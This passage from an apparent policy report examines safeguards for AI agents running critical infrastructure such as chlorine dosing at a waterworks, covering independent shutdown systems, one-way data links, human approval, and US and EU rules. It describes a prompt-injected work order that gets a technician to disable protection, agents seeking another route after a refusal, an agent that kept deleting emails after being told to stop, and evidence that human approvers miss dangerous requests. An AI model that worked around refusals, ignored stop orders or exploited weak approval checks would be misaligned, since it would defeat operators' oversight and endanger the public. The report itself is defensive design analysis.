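The calculation only holds if the agent can't write to either layer. The agent is the source of the errors, so an agent that can also alter the protection is itself a common cause. In practice, the utility has to look for more than the obvious permission to change a trip point. The agent should have no way to:

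- change the controller's maximum dose or the program in either controller;
- bypass the shutdown system or put it in maintenance mode;
- reset it after a trip;
- recalibrate its sensor;
- read the passwords or keys of people who can do any of these things.

The agent does benefit from reading the shutdown system's status, because an agent that doesn't know the dosing pump has tripped may keep raising the chlorine target as the level falls. The IEC allows the two systems to exchange operating information as long as this doesn't compromise safety, so the shutdown system can send its status out without accepting anything back.

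Some ways of disabling a protection involve people. The agent can create work orders (c), and a work order might ask a technician to take the chlorine shutdown out of service for calibration. If a prompt injection produced that order, the technician would disable the protection on the outsider's behalf, even though the agent had no permission to change it. The utility could accept such orders only from a named engineer.

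A coding agent could also weaken both the control and safety layers before the plant starts. The 61508 Association warns that integrated designs let the same people engineer control and safety, and recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. If both teams use the same AI model to write their code, they may still make the same mistakes, which separate teams are meant to prevent.

The gateway that limits the agent's targets to between 0.8 and 2.0 mg/L is useful, but the calculation should count it as part of the control system because the staff who manage the agent probably manage the gateway too, perhaps on the same network. The controller's maximum is also part of the control system, so an assessor might give it less credit than the 1 in 10 assumed here.

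The most dependable limit on an agent may be a physical one. IEC notes that designers should make a process inherently safe where practicable. A waterworks could fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose at normal flow, whatever command it receives, or feed the pump from a small tank that staff refill each day. However, the pump must be big enough to treat the dirty river water that storms bring, so it may still be able to overdose clean water.

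### Triton

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with Triton, malicious software that could change what the controllers did. The plant shut down in June and again in August, because the intruders' activity caused faults and the controllers moved the process to its safe state. Investigators found the software after the second shutdown. Nobody was hurt, but an intruder who controlled both the process and its safety system could have caused an explosion or a toxic release and kept the safety system from preventing it. In 2022 US prosecutors announced charges over the intrusion against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

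The plant had separate safety controllers, as the standards recommend, but they were no longer independent because outsiders could reach and reprogram them over a network. The intruders' own errors triggered the shutdowns, which shows the value of equipment that fails safe. The shutdowns were partly luck, and a more careful intruder might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its protection.

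A SIL certificate gives little assurance against such an attack. Its probabilities cover equipment that breaks, and IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many design and human causes of failure only qualitatively. According to IEC, the draft third edition of 61508 requires designers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but otherwise sets no requirements for it and refers them to separate security standards. If a utility connected a certified SIL 3 shutdown system to its office network, an attacker might be able to switch it off, however reliable the equipment was.

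Operators can't assume that their control networks are free of intruders. In April 2026 a CISA official said that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China, had targeted operational technology (OT) systems to gain and keep access (CISA (2026)). In the same announcement, an FBI official said that no single control makes OT resilient and that operators need several layers of defence.

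### Nuclear plants and one-way links

US nuclear rules make separating protection from control a basic design requirement for reactors. The general design criteria in the federal code, whose headings CustomsMobile reproduces, include one on the protection system's independence (criterion 22). Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if, for example, it loses power. Under criterion 24, which covers separation from control systems, the protection system must still meet all its reliability and independence requirements after a failure in the control system.

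The detailed rules come from IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the NRC has written into its regulations. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide to the 2018 edition of that standard, covers the data links between digital systems. A fault that arrives through such a link must not spread into a safety function. Designers must also address common-cause failures, but they don't always have to install a second, different kind of equipment, because the NRC now accepts some arguments based on how likely and how serious a failure would be.

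The draft also defines a "predictable and repeatable" safety system as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and whose actions have timing that engineers can define in advance. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into language models. Turning it off would help with repeatability, but nobody could list in advance how the model would respond to every combination of readings. An AI agent would therefore be very hard to qualify as part of a reactor's safety system, although the rule doesn't stop a plant from using one elsewhere.

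Nuclear cyber security adds a physical barrier. Since 2009 a federal rule, 10 CFR 73.54, has required reactor operators to protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency functions against cyberattack. The NRC's guidance on the rule, Regulatory Guide 5.71, sets out five security levels, from 0 (the public internet) to 4 (the most protected systems). The Purdue model numbers its levels the other way, with the pumps at 0. In the guide's model, data can flow only outwards from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2.

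A data diode is a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. In its 2025 draft, the NRC says its staff would accept such a device as a means of ensuring that a safety system has no electronic path for unauthorised access. An agent on the business network could then analyse a reactor's temperature records, but an attacker who stole the agent's key or tricked it with an email would have no way into the safety system.

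A diode leaves gaps. Engineers still have to bring in software updates, often on portable media, and that route needs its own checks. A person can also act on an agent's bad advice, and a diode does not restrain an agent that runs on the protected side.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed revising its security rules, including those on cyber security, to replace detailed prescriptions with risk-based performance goals. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years for the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 11 January 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Performance goals would give plants more freedom to adopt new technology, but they are harder to inspect, because an inspector can confirm a one-way link by examining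 the hardware but has to judge a plant's argument that another arrangement is as good.

### Pushing data out

CISA and its partners advise operators in every sector to favor designs in which the control network sends out the data an AI system needs and the AI system has no persistent access inward. If the data has to cross into the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and a staging area where staff can audit what passes through. These measures are meant to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent path for attackers. The agencies also warn that collecting operational data in one place creates a new target, since an attacker could use it to plan a more damaging intrusion.

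This suits most of what the waterworks agent does. The historian can send copies of its records to a database on the business network, where the agent reads them (a) alongside suppliers' emails (b). It rules out permission (d), because changing the chlorine setpoint requires something to travel inwards. The utility would have three choices:

- The agent recommends a target and control-room staff enter it. Nothing crosses inward electronically.
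- The utility runs a separate dosing agent inside the control network, with no email and no internet connection. This agent can act, but the utility must host the model itself and bring in each update by hand.
- The agent on the business network leaves a proposed target in the staging area. The control system checks there every few minutes, accepts only a single number within a fixed range, and ignores everything else.

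The third option still allows outside influence, but only through a single number, and no one on the business network can use it to open a session on a control-room computer. It would be a compromise with the agencies' advice, and the utility would need strong protection behind it. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

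### Run-time assurance

Shutting down a process is drastic, and operators may hesitate to install a safety system that does it often. Run-time assurance is less disruptive. A complex controller runs the process, and if the process nears the edge of its safe range, a simple monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have tested or mathematically verified. The complex controller can be opaque because safety depends on the monitor and the backup.

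The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, with the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft had a sophisticated flight controller written for it and a second, simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for decades. Pilots got the benefits of the sophisticated controller as long as the aircraft stayed within conditions that the simpler one could also handle.

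A waterworks could apply the same idea. The agent would choose the chlorine target, and the backup would be an ordinary program that holds chlorine at 1.2 mg/L and adjusts the pump to the water flow. CISA and its partners likewise advise operators to set thresholds at which an AI-enabled process reverts to conventional automation or manual operation.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the chlorine must stay below 3.0 mg/L and treated water takes 20 minutes to flow from the dosing point to the sensor. After the switch, the reading will keep rising for another 20 minutes. The monitor therefore has to switch before the limit:

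switching point = limit − (rate of rise × delay)

The monitor must switch at 2.8 mg/L if the reading is rising by 0.01 mg/L a minute, and at 2.2 mg/L if it is rising by 0.04 mg/L a minute. A cautious monitor will sometimes take over when the agent was handling a storm correctly, and the agent becomes less useful each time.

The guarantee covers only the conditions that the engineers assumed. The backup program may hold 1.2 mg/L while a flood makes 1.2 mg/L inadequate. If the monitor and the agent share a faulty sensor, the monitor won't switch to the backup. The approach also needs a safe range that software can measure and a simple controller that can do an acceptable version of the job. Chlorine dosing, aircraft and voltage control have both, but there is no simple verified controller for answering a supplier's email.

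### What a physical limit cannot catch

A trip point works on one measurement at one place, so many small actions can cause harm without crossing it. Chlorine reacts with plant matter in river water to form by-products, and US rules limit some of them as a yearly average. An agent that held the chlorine target at 2.0 mg/L all year might push the town over that limit without approaching a shutdown at 3.0. An agent could also start and stop a pump every few minutes, each time within its rated load, and wear it out in a season. The utility needs a counter that adds up the agent's actions over time, and someone other than the people responsible for the agent should also look at it.

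Actions that are harmless at each site can also cause harm together. Suppose a company's agent manages 100,000 electric car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts. If the agent switches them all on at once, each house's circuit breaker carries only an ordinary load, but the grid has to supply another 700 megawatts within seconds, about the output of a large power station unit. Grid operators have protection against a sudden shortage, but it works by cutting off customers.

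This can happen without an attacker or an AI system. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centres to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, according to a review by NERC. Voltage and frequency rose, though not enough to cause a blackout. Each data centre's equipment had protected its own site as intended. Within a single plant, IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels venting into the same flare. For car chargers, someone with a view of the whole region would have to set the limit, for example by capping how fast any one company may change its total load. Random delays at each charger would also help, if the agent can't turn them off.

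An independent device also needs something physical to measure. It can't detect a false work order, a fraudulent payment or a message that gives away private information. For records, the partial equivalent is a backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The agent's credentials could reach PocketOS's backups, and the command that deleted its data deleted them too, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

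Some services can't be made safe just by shutting them down. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the reactor is safe only while its cooling works. An air traffic control centre can't stop while aircraft are in the air, and an ambulance dispatcher can't stop at all. At the waterworks, cutting the dosing pump prevents an overdose but lets poorly disinfected water through unless the shutdown system also stops the flow out of the plant. Stopping that flow leaves the town dependent on stored water. If the town uses 10 million litres a day and the tank holds 5 million, staff have 12 hours to restore treatment.

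This makes the shutdown system a way to cause harm. If a fault or an outsider's manipulation leads the agent to request dangerous doses repeatedly, nobody is poisoned, but the plant may keep tripping until the tank runs dry. IEC requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips, and the same reasoning applies to trips that are individually justified. After one or two such trips, the utility should disconnect the agent and leave dosing to the simple controller, so that the shutdown system remains a last resort.

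## Human approval and withdrawal of access

A shutdown system acts only when the water is close to dangerous. A staff member who reviews the agent's requests can refuse any of them, including work orders and payments, before anything changes. But reviewing requests takes staff time, and people who approve them all day tend to stop reading them.

### Which actions should wait

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because text in an email could otherwise lead the agent to treat a dangerous change as routine.

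Software practitioners apply similar criteria. Those in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered writing, deleting and system-level access risky, but they also weighed the consequences and whether they could undo the action. The utility could sort the waterworks agent's actions like this:

| Permission | Goes ahead | Waits for a person | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the sensor history | All reads | | |
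| (b) Read suppliers' emails | Suppliers with open orders | Other senders | |
| (c) Create work orders | Routine maintenance | Work that takes a pump out of service | Work on the chlorine shutdown system |
| (d) Change the chlorine setpoint | 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L in a storm, by at most 0.3 an hour | A faster change, or a target up to 2.5 mg/L | Anything above 2.5 mg/L |
| (e) Send messages outside | Replies about open orders | New recipients, or any message that commits money | Bulk sensor data |

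### What an approval covers

Suppose the target is already 2.0 mg/L at two in the morning, the chlorine reading is still falling, and the agent requests 2.3. An approval step could work as follows:

1. The gateway holds the request and alerts the engineer on duty.
2. It shows the current and requested targets, the live chlorine and river readings, and how long staff would need to reverse the change. These come from the plant's own systems, not from the agent.
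3. The engineer approves with their own credential.
4. The gateway signs a record that names the agent, the engineer, the setpoint, the old and new values, and an expiry time ten minutes away.
5. It checks the request against the record, sends the change once and marks the approval as used.

If the approval specified only "change the setpoint", the agent could reuse it to change the setpoint to 2.5. If someone has changed the target since the engineer reviewed it, the gateway should cancel the approval and request a new one. For the most dangerous actions, the utility could require a second approver, as under a two-person rule.

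If an approval request goes unanswered for a few minutes, the gateway should call a second person, and sound an alarm if nobody answers. Treating silence as consent would defeat the purpose of requiring approval, but letting the request lapse could leave the town with too little chlorine.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. If the engineer refuses 2.3, the agent might request 2.2 or write a work order asking a technician to adjust the pump by hand. The refusal should therefore block every increase until the engineer lifts it.

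Most approval prompts in today's products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. Approving it looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little.

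An operator can instead ask staff to approve a plan, such as "raise the target to 2.0 mg/L by 4 a.m., hold it there until the river clears, then return to 1.2". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual requests, although users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. The gateway must still turn the approved plan into limits, or the agent could depart from it.

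### The load on reviewers

If an agent takes 300 actions in a 12-hour shift and a person needs 3 minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 15 hours. If only the 30 actions that change equipment need approval, review would take 90 minutes. Reviewing all 300 in those 90 minutes would leave 18 seconds for each.

The average understates the review workload at busy times. If 15 of the 30 requests arrive during the worst hour of a storm, reviewing them takes 45 minutes of that hour, when the engineer also has to run the plant.

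*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code produced 84% fewer permission prompts when it could work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little harm. A similar reduction at the waterworks would leave 48 requests, which would take 2 hours 24 minutes to review. But an agent can't dose real water inside a sandbox, so the remaining requests would include the most important ones.

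### Do approvers catch errors?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events it failed to mention, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The flight task resembles control-room work in that people watch instruments while a computer advises them, but mistakes in the simulation had no real consequences.

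Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of individual requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

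An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a human check after the software would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Control-room engineers might do better, because they know their plant, are responsible for it, and might see 30 requests in a shift rather than hundreds. But if they did no better than the testers, approval would reduce the dangerous setpoint requests that get through from two a year to about 1.7, a much smaller reduction than the factor of 10 that engineers might expect from a layer of protection. Anthropic still recommends that people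 review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

People outside software also approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% of this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

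A second group, which first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked even less. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the requests arrived, they approved 67% of those outside the task. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones a decision, so the waterworks should put actions that the agent never needs in the "refused outright" column.

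Many users switch permission prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Options, Not Clicks* reports that of 16 people screened for a user study, only three read prompts carefully, while the other 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

As users gain experience with an agent, they may change how they supervise it rather than stop supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed correction or missing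 technical details (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%), so the higher rate is weak evidence that users are catching dangerous actions.

A record of approvals is poor evidence for giving an agent more freedom, because the engineer may have approved requests without reading them. A utility could measure attention by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, which an access gateway would block whatever the engineer decided. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An engineer who misses several fakes may need fewer requests to review, more information about each one, or a rest.

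### Two officials disagree

US officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let AI tools do the work and report back to employees, while restricting the tools' privileges and monitoring them continuously.

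Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "in the loop", which can mean approving every step or supervising and being able to intervene. If Phogat means approving every step, the waterworks would need 15 hours of review per shift, but it could manage if he means only that a person must approve the 30 changes to equipment.

Rojas's arrangement suits actions that staff can reverse after reading a report. A mistaken work order for a pump inspection wastes an hour of a technician's time, but a report on a chlorine overdose may arrive after people have drunk the water. His point about staffing applies beyond approval, since an agency that can't spare people to review an agent may not have enough people to take over its work.

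### Three ways to withdraw access

The utility, the model's developer or a government can cut off an agent, with very different consequences for the town.

| Who acts | How | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| The utility | Cancels the agent's credential and stops its running copies | One agent at one utility |
| The developer | Stops running the model, or closes a customer's account | Every agent that depends on that model or account |
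| A government | Orders the developer to restrict or stop the model | Potentially every customer's agents at once |

The utility can choose when to disconnect the agent and have staff ready. It has to stop the agent through the credential or the gateway, because the agent may not obey a message. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and kept going when she told it to stop.

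Staff also need written triggers for withdrawing access, which Knight Capital lacked, and any engineer on shift should have the authority to cut off the agent without finding a manager. The gateway should then list the agent's unfinished work, such as a request for a technician to isolate a pump or an incomplete order for a part.

A developer might suspend a model because it has found a security flaw or because the model has misbehaved for another customer. A utility could therefore lose access without warning, even if it has done nothing wrong. If the utility runs its own downloaded copy, the developer can't switch it off. This protects the service, but it also means that a government order to the developer wouldn't stop a dangerous copy.

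### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the US government such a power. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would place no duties on an ordinary water utility.

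Companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

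Incidents under the bill include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by disobeying the operator in a critical infrastructure setting. This category has no minimum level of harm. If the dosing agent at one waterworks disobeyed its instructions in pursuit of such a goal, the department could in principle act against the model that hundreds of other utilities use, although its order would have to be proportionate.

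The bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules on shutdown capability, along with measures such as moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the bill doesn't repeat that duty for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. The company must tell operators and users about an order where practicable, but only after receiving it, so a utility might learn of a shutdown as it happened. The sponsors could fix this by requiring the department to check which essential services depend on a model before it issues an order, and to give those services a short transition period where the danger allows.

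The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore might not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cited, because that attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the rival Frontier Act would let the commerce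 secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The government may not need either bill to interrupt access. According to the sponsors' statement, the Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*).

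### Running without the agent

No matter who withdraws the agent, the town still needs water. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend designing systems that keep some functions when others stop and that can return to a version known to work. At the waterworks, the simple dosing program could take over whenever the agent stopped responding for a few minutes, and the control room would get an alarm.

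An earlier version of the same model is a weaker backup than a model from another developer, because it might have the same flaw and a suspended account would cut off both versions. The utility would have to test the other developer's model in advance with the same tools and limits. Either backup could also stop if the utility lost its internet connection.

After an agent's access is withdrawn, staff have to do its remaining work by hand. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions a shift and a person needs 5 minutes for each. All 300 would take 25 hours, more than two people's full time. The 30 that change equipment would take two and a half hours, which one person could manage. A fallback plan therefore has to specify which work continues and which work, such as tidying maintenance records, can wait for a week.

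People also lose skills that they don't use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, explained that automation takes over the routine work that keeps staff in practice, then hands control back when something unusual happens, which is when they need their skills most. If six engineers at the waterworks shared three setpoint changes a day, each made about 180 a year. After the agent takes over, an engineer could go a year without making one and then have to set the chemical dose for water from a flooded river at night.

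An engineer who only approves the agent's requests can learn to recognise a reasonable chlorine dose without being able to calculate one. To keep staff in practice, the utility could turn the agent off for one shift a month, including some shifts during storms, and have them calculate the dose themselves. It should record how long they took to notice that the agent was off, how long they took to regain control, and whether the chlorine stayed within range. At least one drill a year should be unannounced, since a model may be suspended without warning.

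In December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

A suspension can be harder to handle than a local failure because it affects many places at once. A neighbouring utility may be able to lend an engineer if one waterworks loses its agent. But if 200 lose theirs on the same night and each needs one more person on both 12-hour shifts, the region needs 400 extra people a day, and no neighbour has anyone to spare. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking utilities which model their agents run on and how long they have shown they can operate without it.

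## What existing rules require and where they stop

Operators can find plenty of official advice on safely connecting AI agents to control systems. Binding rules are scarcer, and most predate commercial AI agents. Whether a rule applies depends on the sector, the country and sometimes the operator's size.

### The allied guidance

Two documents from groups of allied security agencies come closest to covering this subject. CISA and partners, including German and Dutch agencies, published one on AI in operational technology in December 2025. Its guidance is for operators to understand AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the guidance, they should also check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a newer, more complicated one.

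Much of the advice concerns suppliers. CISA and its partners want operators to negotiate contracts that require a supplier to:

- disclose the AI features in its products and where the models run;
- tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- let the operator turn AI features off.

They also tell operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and to log each AI system under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

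ASD's ACSC and its partners followed in May 2026 with guidance on AI agents. Its central advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Under the guidance, operators should start small and widen an agent's access in stages. They should also prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs that record their actions, and require a person to approve any request to delete logs.

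Under the December guidance, the water utility's agent could adjust the chlorine dose if a person stayed involved and the plant could fall back on ordinary automation. The May guidance advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, which would exclude dosing because a wrong dose could poison a town. It still describes how people should approve high-stakes actions because, according to the agencies, an agent approved for minor work might progress to riskier work on its own.

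Neither document creates a legal duty. CISA and its partners state that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary", and the May guidance describes itself as general material, not legal advice. A utility that ignores the guidance today and has no accident faces no penalty. After an accident, though, a court might use it to judge whether the utility took reasonable care. An insurer could also make following it a condition of cover.

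### The EU AI Act

The EU's binding AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system is high-risk under this heading only if it meets three conditions:

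- its developer intends it as a safety component;
- its intended use concerns the running of one of the listed services;
- a national government has designated the organisation that uses it as a "critical entity".

A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure, for example by detecting a danger or limiting harm. The draft excludes systems that only inform people, improve efficiency or cut costs.

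The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of AI systems that are and are not high-risk, though none involves chlorine. An AI system that watches traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, as is a pressure sensor that uses AI in a drinking-water network. A system that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change is not high-risk. Neither are tools that forecast electricity demand or grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that errors in those forecasts could affect the grid's stability.

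By this standard, an agent that only recommends a chlorine target is probably outside the category. An agent that sets the target itself looks more like the traffic lights, since it acts on the physical process and a mistake could injure people. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission treats a system as a safety component if its purpose is safety or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. An agent that sets the chlorine target would meet the second condition, whatever its supplier called it.

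A supplier could counter that the agent is a tool for saving chemicals, which sounds like optimisation. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory text, also complicates matters. As reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, it describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people directly but are "not necessary" for the system to function. Read literally, this means the agent could be a safety component if the waterworks could run without it, but, oddly, the case for regulating it would weaken if the plant came to depend on it.

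An agent that adjusts electrical load is harder to classify. It performs a safety function if it disconnects customers to keep the grid stable. But if it schedules car charging for the hours when power is cheap, its supplier will say that it only reduces costs, although switching on 100,000 chargers at once could destabilise the grid.

These readings are provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

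The condition about critical entities affects small operators most. Under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, an organisation is a critical entity only if a member state has identified it as one, according to Springlex's *CER directive* (2022). Two towns could therefore run the same agent on the same kind of pump, and the Act's infrastructure category would cover only the town whose government had designated its waterworks. In September 2025, Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported that most member states had yet to implement the directive.

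### Oversight duties and dates

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act's two-person rule applies only to identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, so the Act would not require a second engineer at a waterworks to confirm a chemical dose.

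Most of these duties fall first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and it may not notice. A utility might have done this if it bought an office assistant for email and later gave it permission (d), the right to change the chlorine setpoint.

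These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

McCann FitzGerald explains that systems already in use by then fall outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private water company that connected its agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Agents often get new models and tools, so much would depend on whether these count as significant changes.

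Even in 2028, the Act will leave most questions about permissions to the provider and the operator. It requires a risk management process, human oversight and protection against tampering, but it does not set the highest dose an agent may request, or forbid an agent that reads strangers' emails from also changing setpoints.

### NIS2

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, is already in force and covers more operators. It applies to energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and other sectors. It generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. Springlex's *Annex I Sectors of high criticality* lists electricity suppliers and the companies that run local distribution networks first.

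These organisations must manage risks to their networks and information systems. The directive's minimum measures include access control, an inventory of assets, supply-chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. An organisation must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

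The directive does not mention AI agents, but an agent with a login is part of the operator's information systems, so a national inspector could ask who approved its access. The directive leaves what counts as adequate access control mostly to national law and the operator's own risk assessment.

More detailed EU rules exist for digital companies such as cloud providers and data centres. The regulation that Springlex (2024) reproduces requires their management, or staff with the authority to manage risks, to accept any risk that remains after treatment. ENISA's *Implementing Guidance* (2024), a consultation draft from the EU's cyber security agency, has separate chapters on access rights, privileged accounts and background checks. A waterworks that rents its agent from a cloud company might therefore have less detailed obligations than its supplier.

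### American rules by sector

The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2. Each sector has its own rules, and the table compares five of them.

| Sector | Who must comply | Do the rules cover access by software? | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations | Partly. NERC's standards cover network traffic and suppliers' sessions, but the strictest remote-access rules apply only to access "by a person" | Regional bodies that work for NERC, under FERC |
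| Nuclear | Reactor operators | Yes. The most protected computers may send data out but accept none from less protected levels | NRC |
| Pipelines | Operators that the government has notified, about 100 at first | Yes, for systems the operator identifies as critical | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) |
| Water | Systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which must assess their risks | No federal standard says who or what may change a setpoint | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the assessments, mostly states for the plants |
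| Finance | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Yes. Rule 15c3-5 covers every order, whatever produced it | SEC and FINRA |

Some sectors have stricter rules than others partly because of their history. Nuclear regulators started from concern about reactor accidents, and the SEC from concern about the speed of automated trading. Pipelines and water systems had little or no mandatory cybersecurity until recently, and the government's attempts to require it had very different results in the two sectors.

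### Pipelines after Colonial

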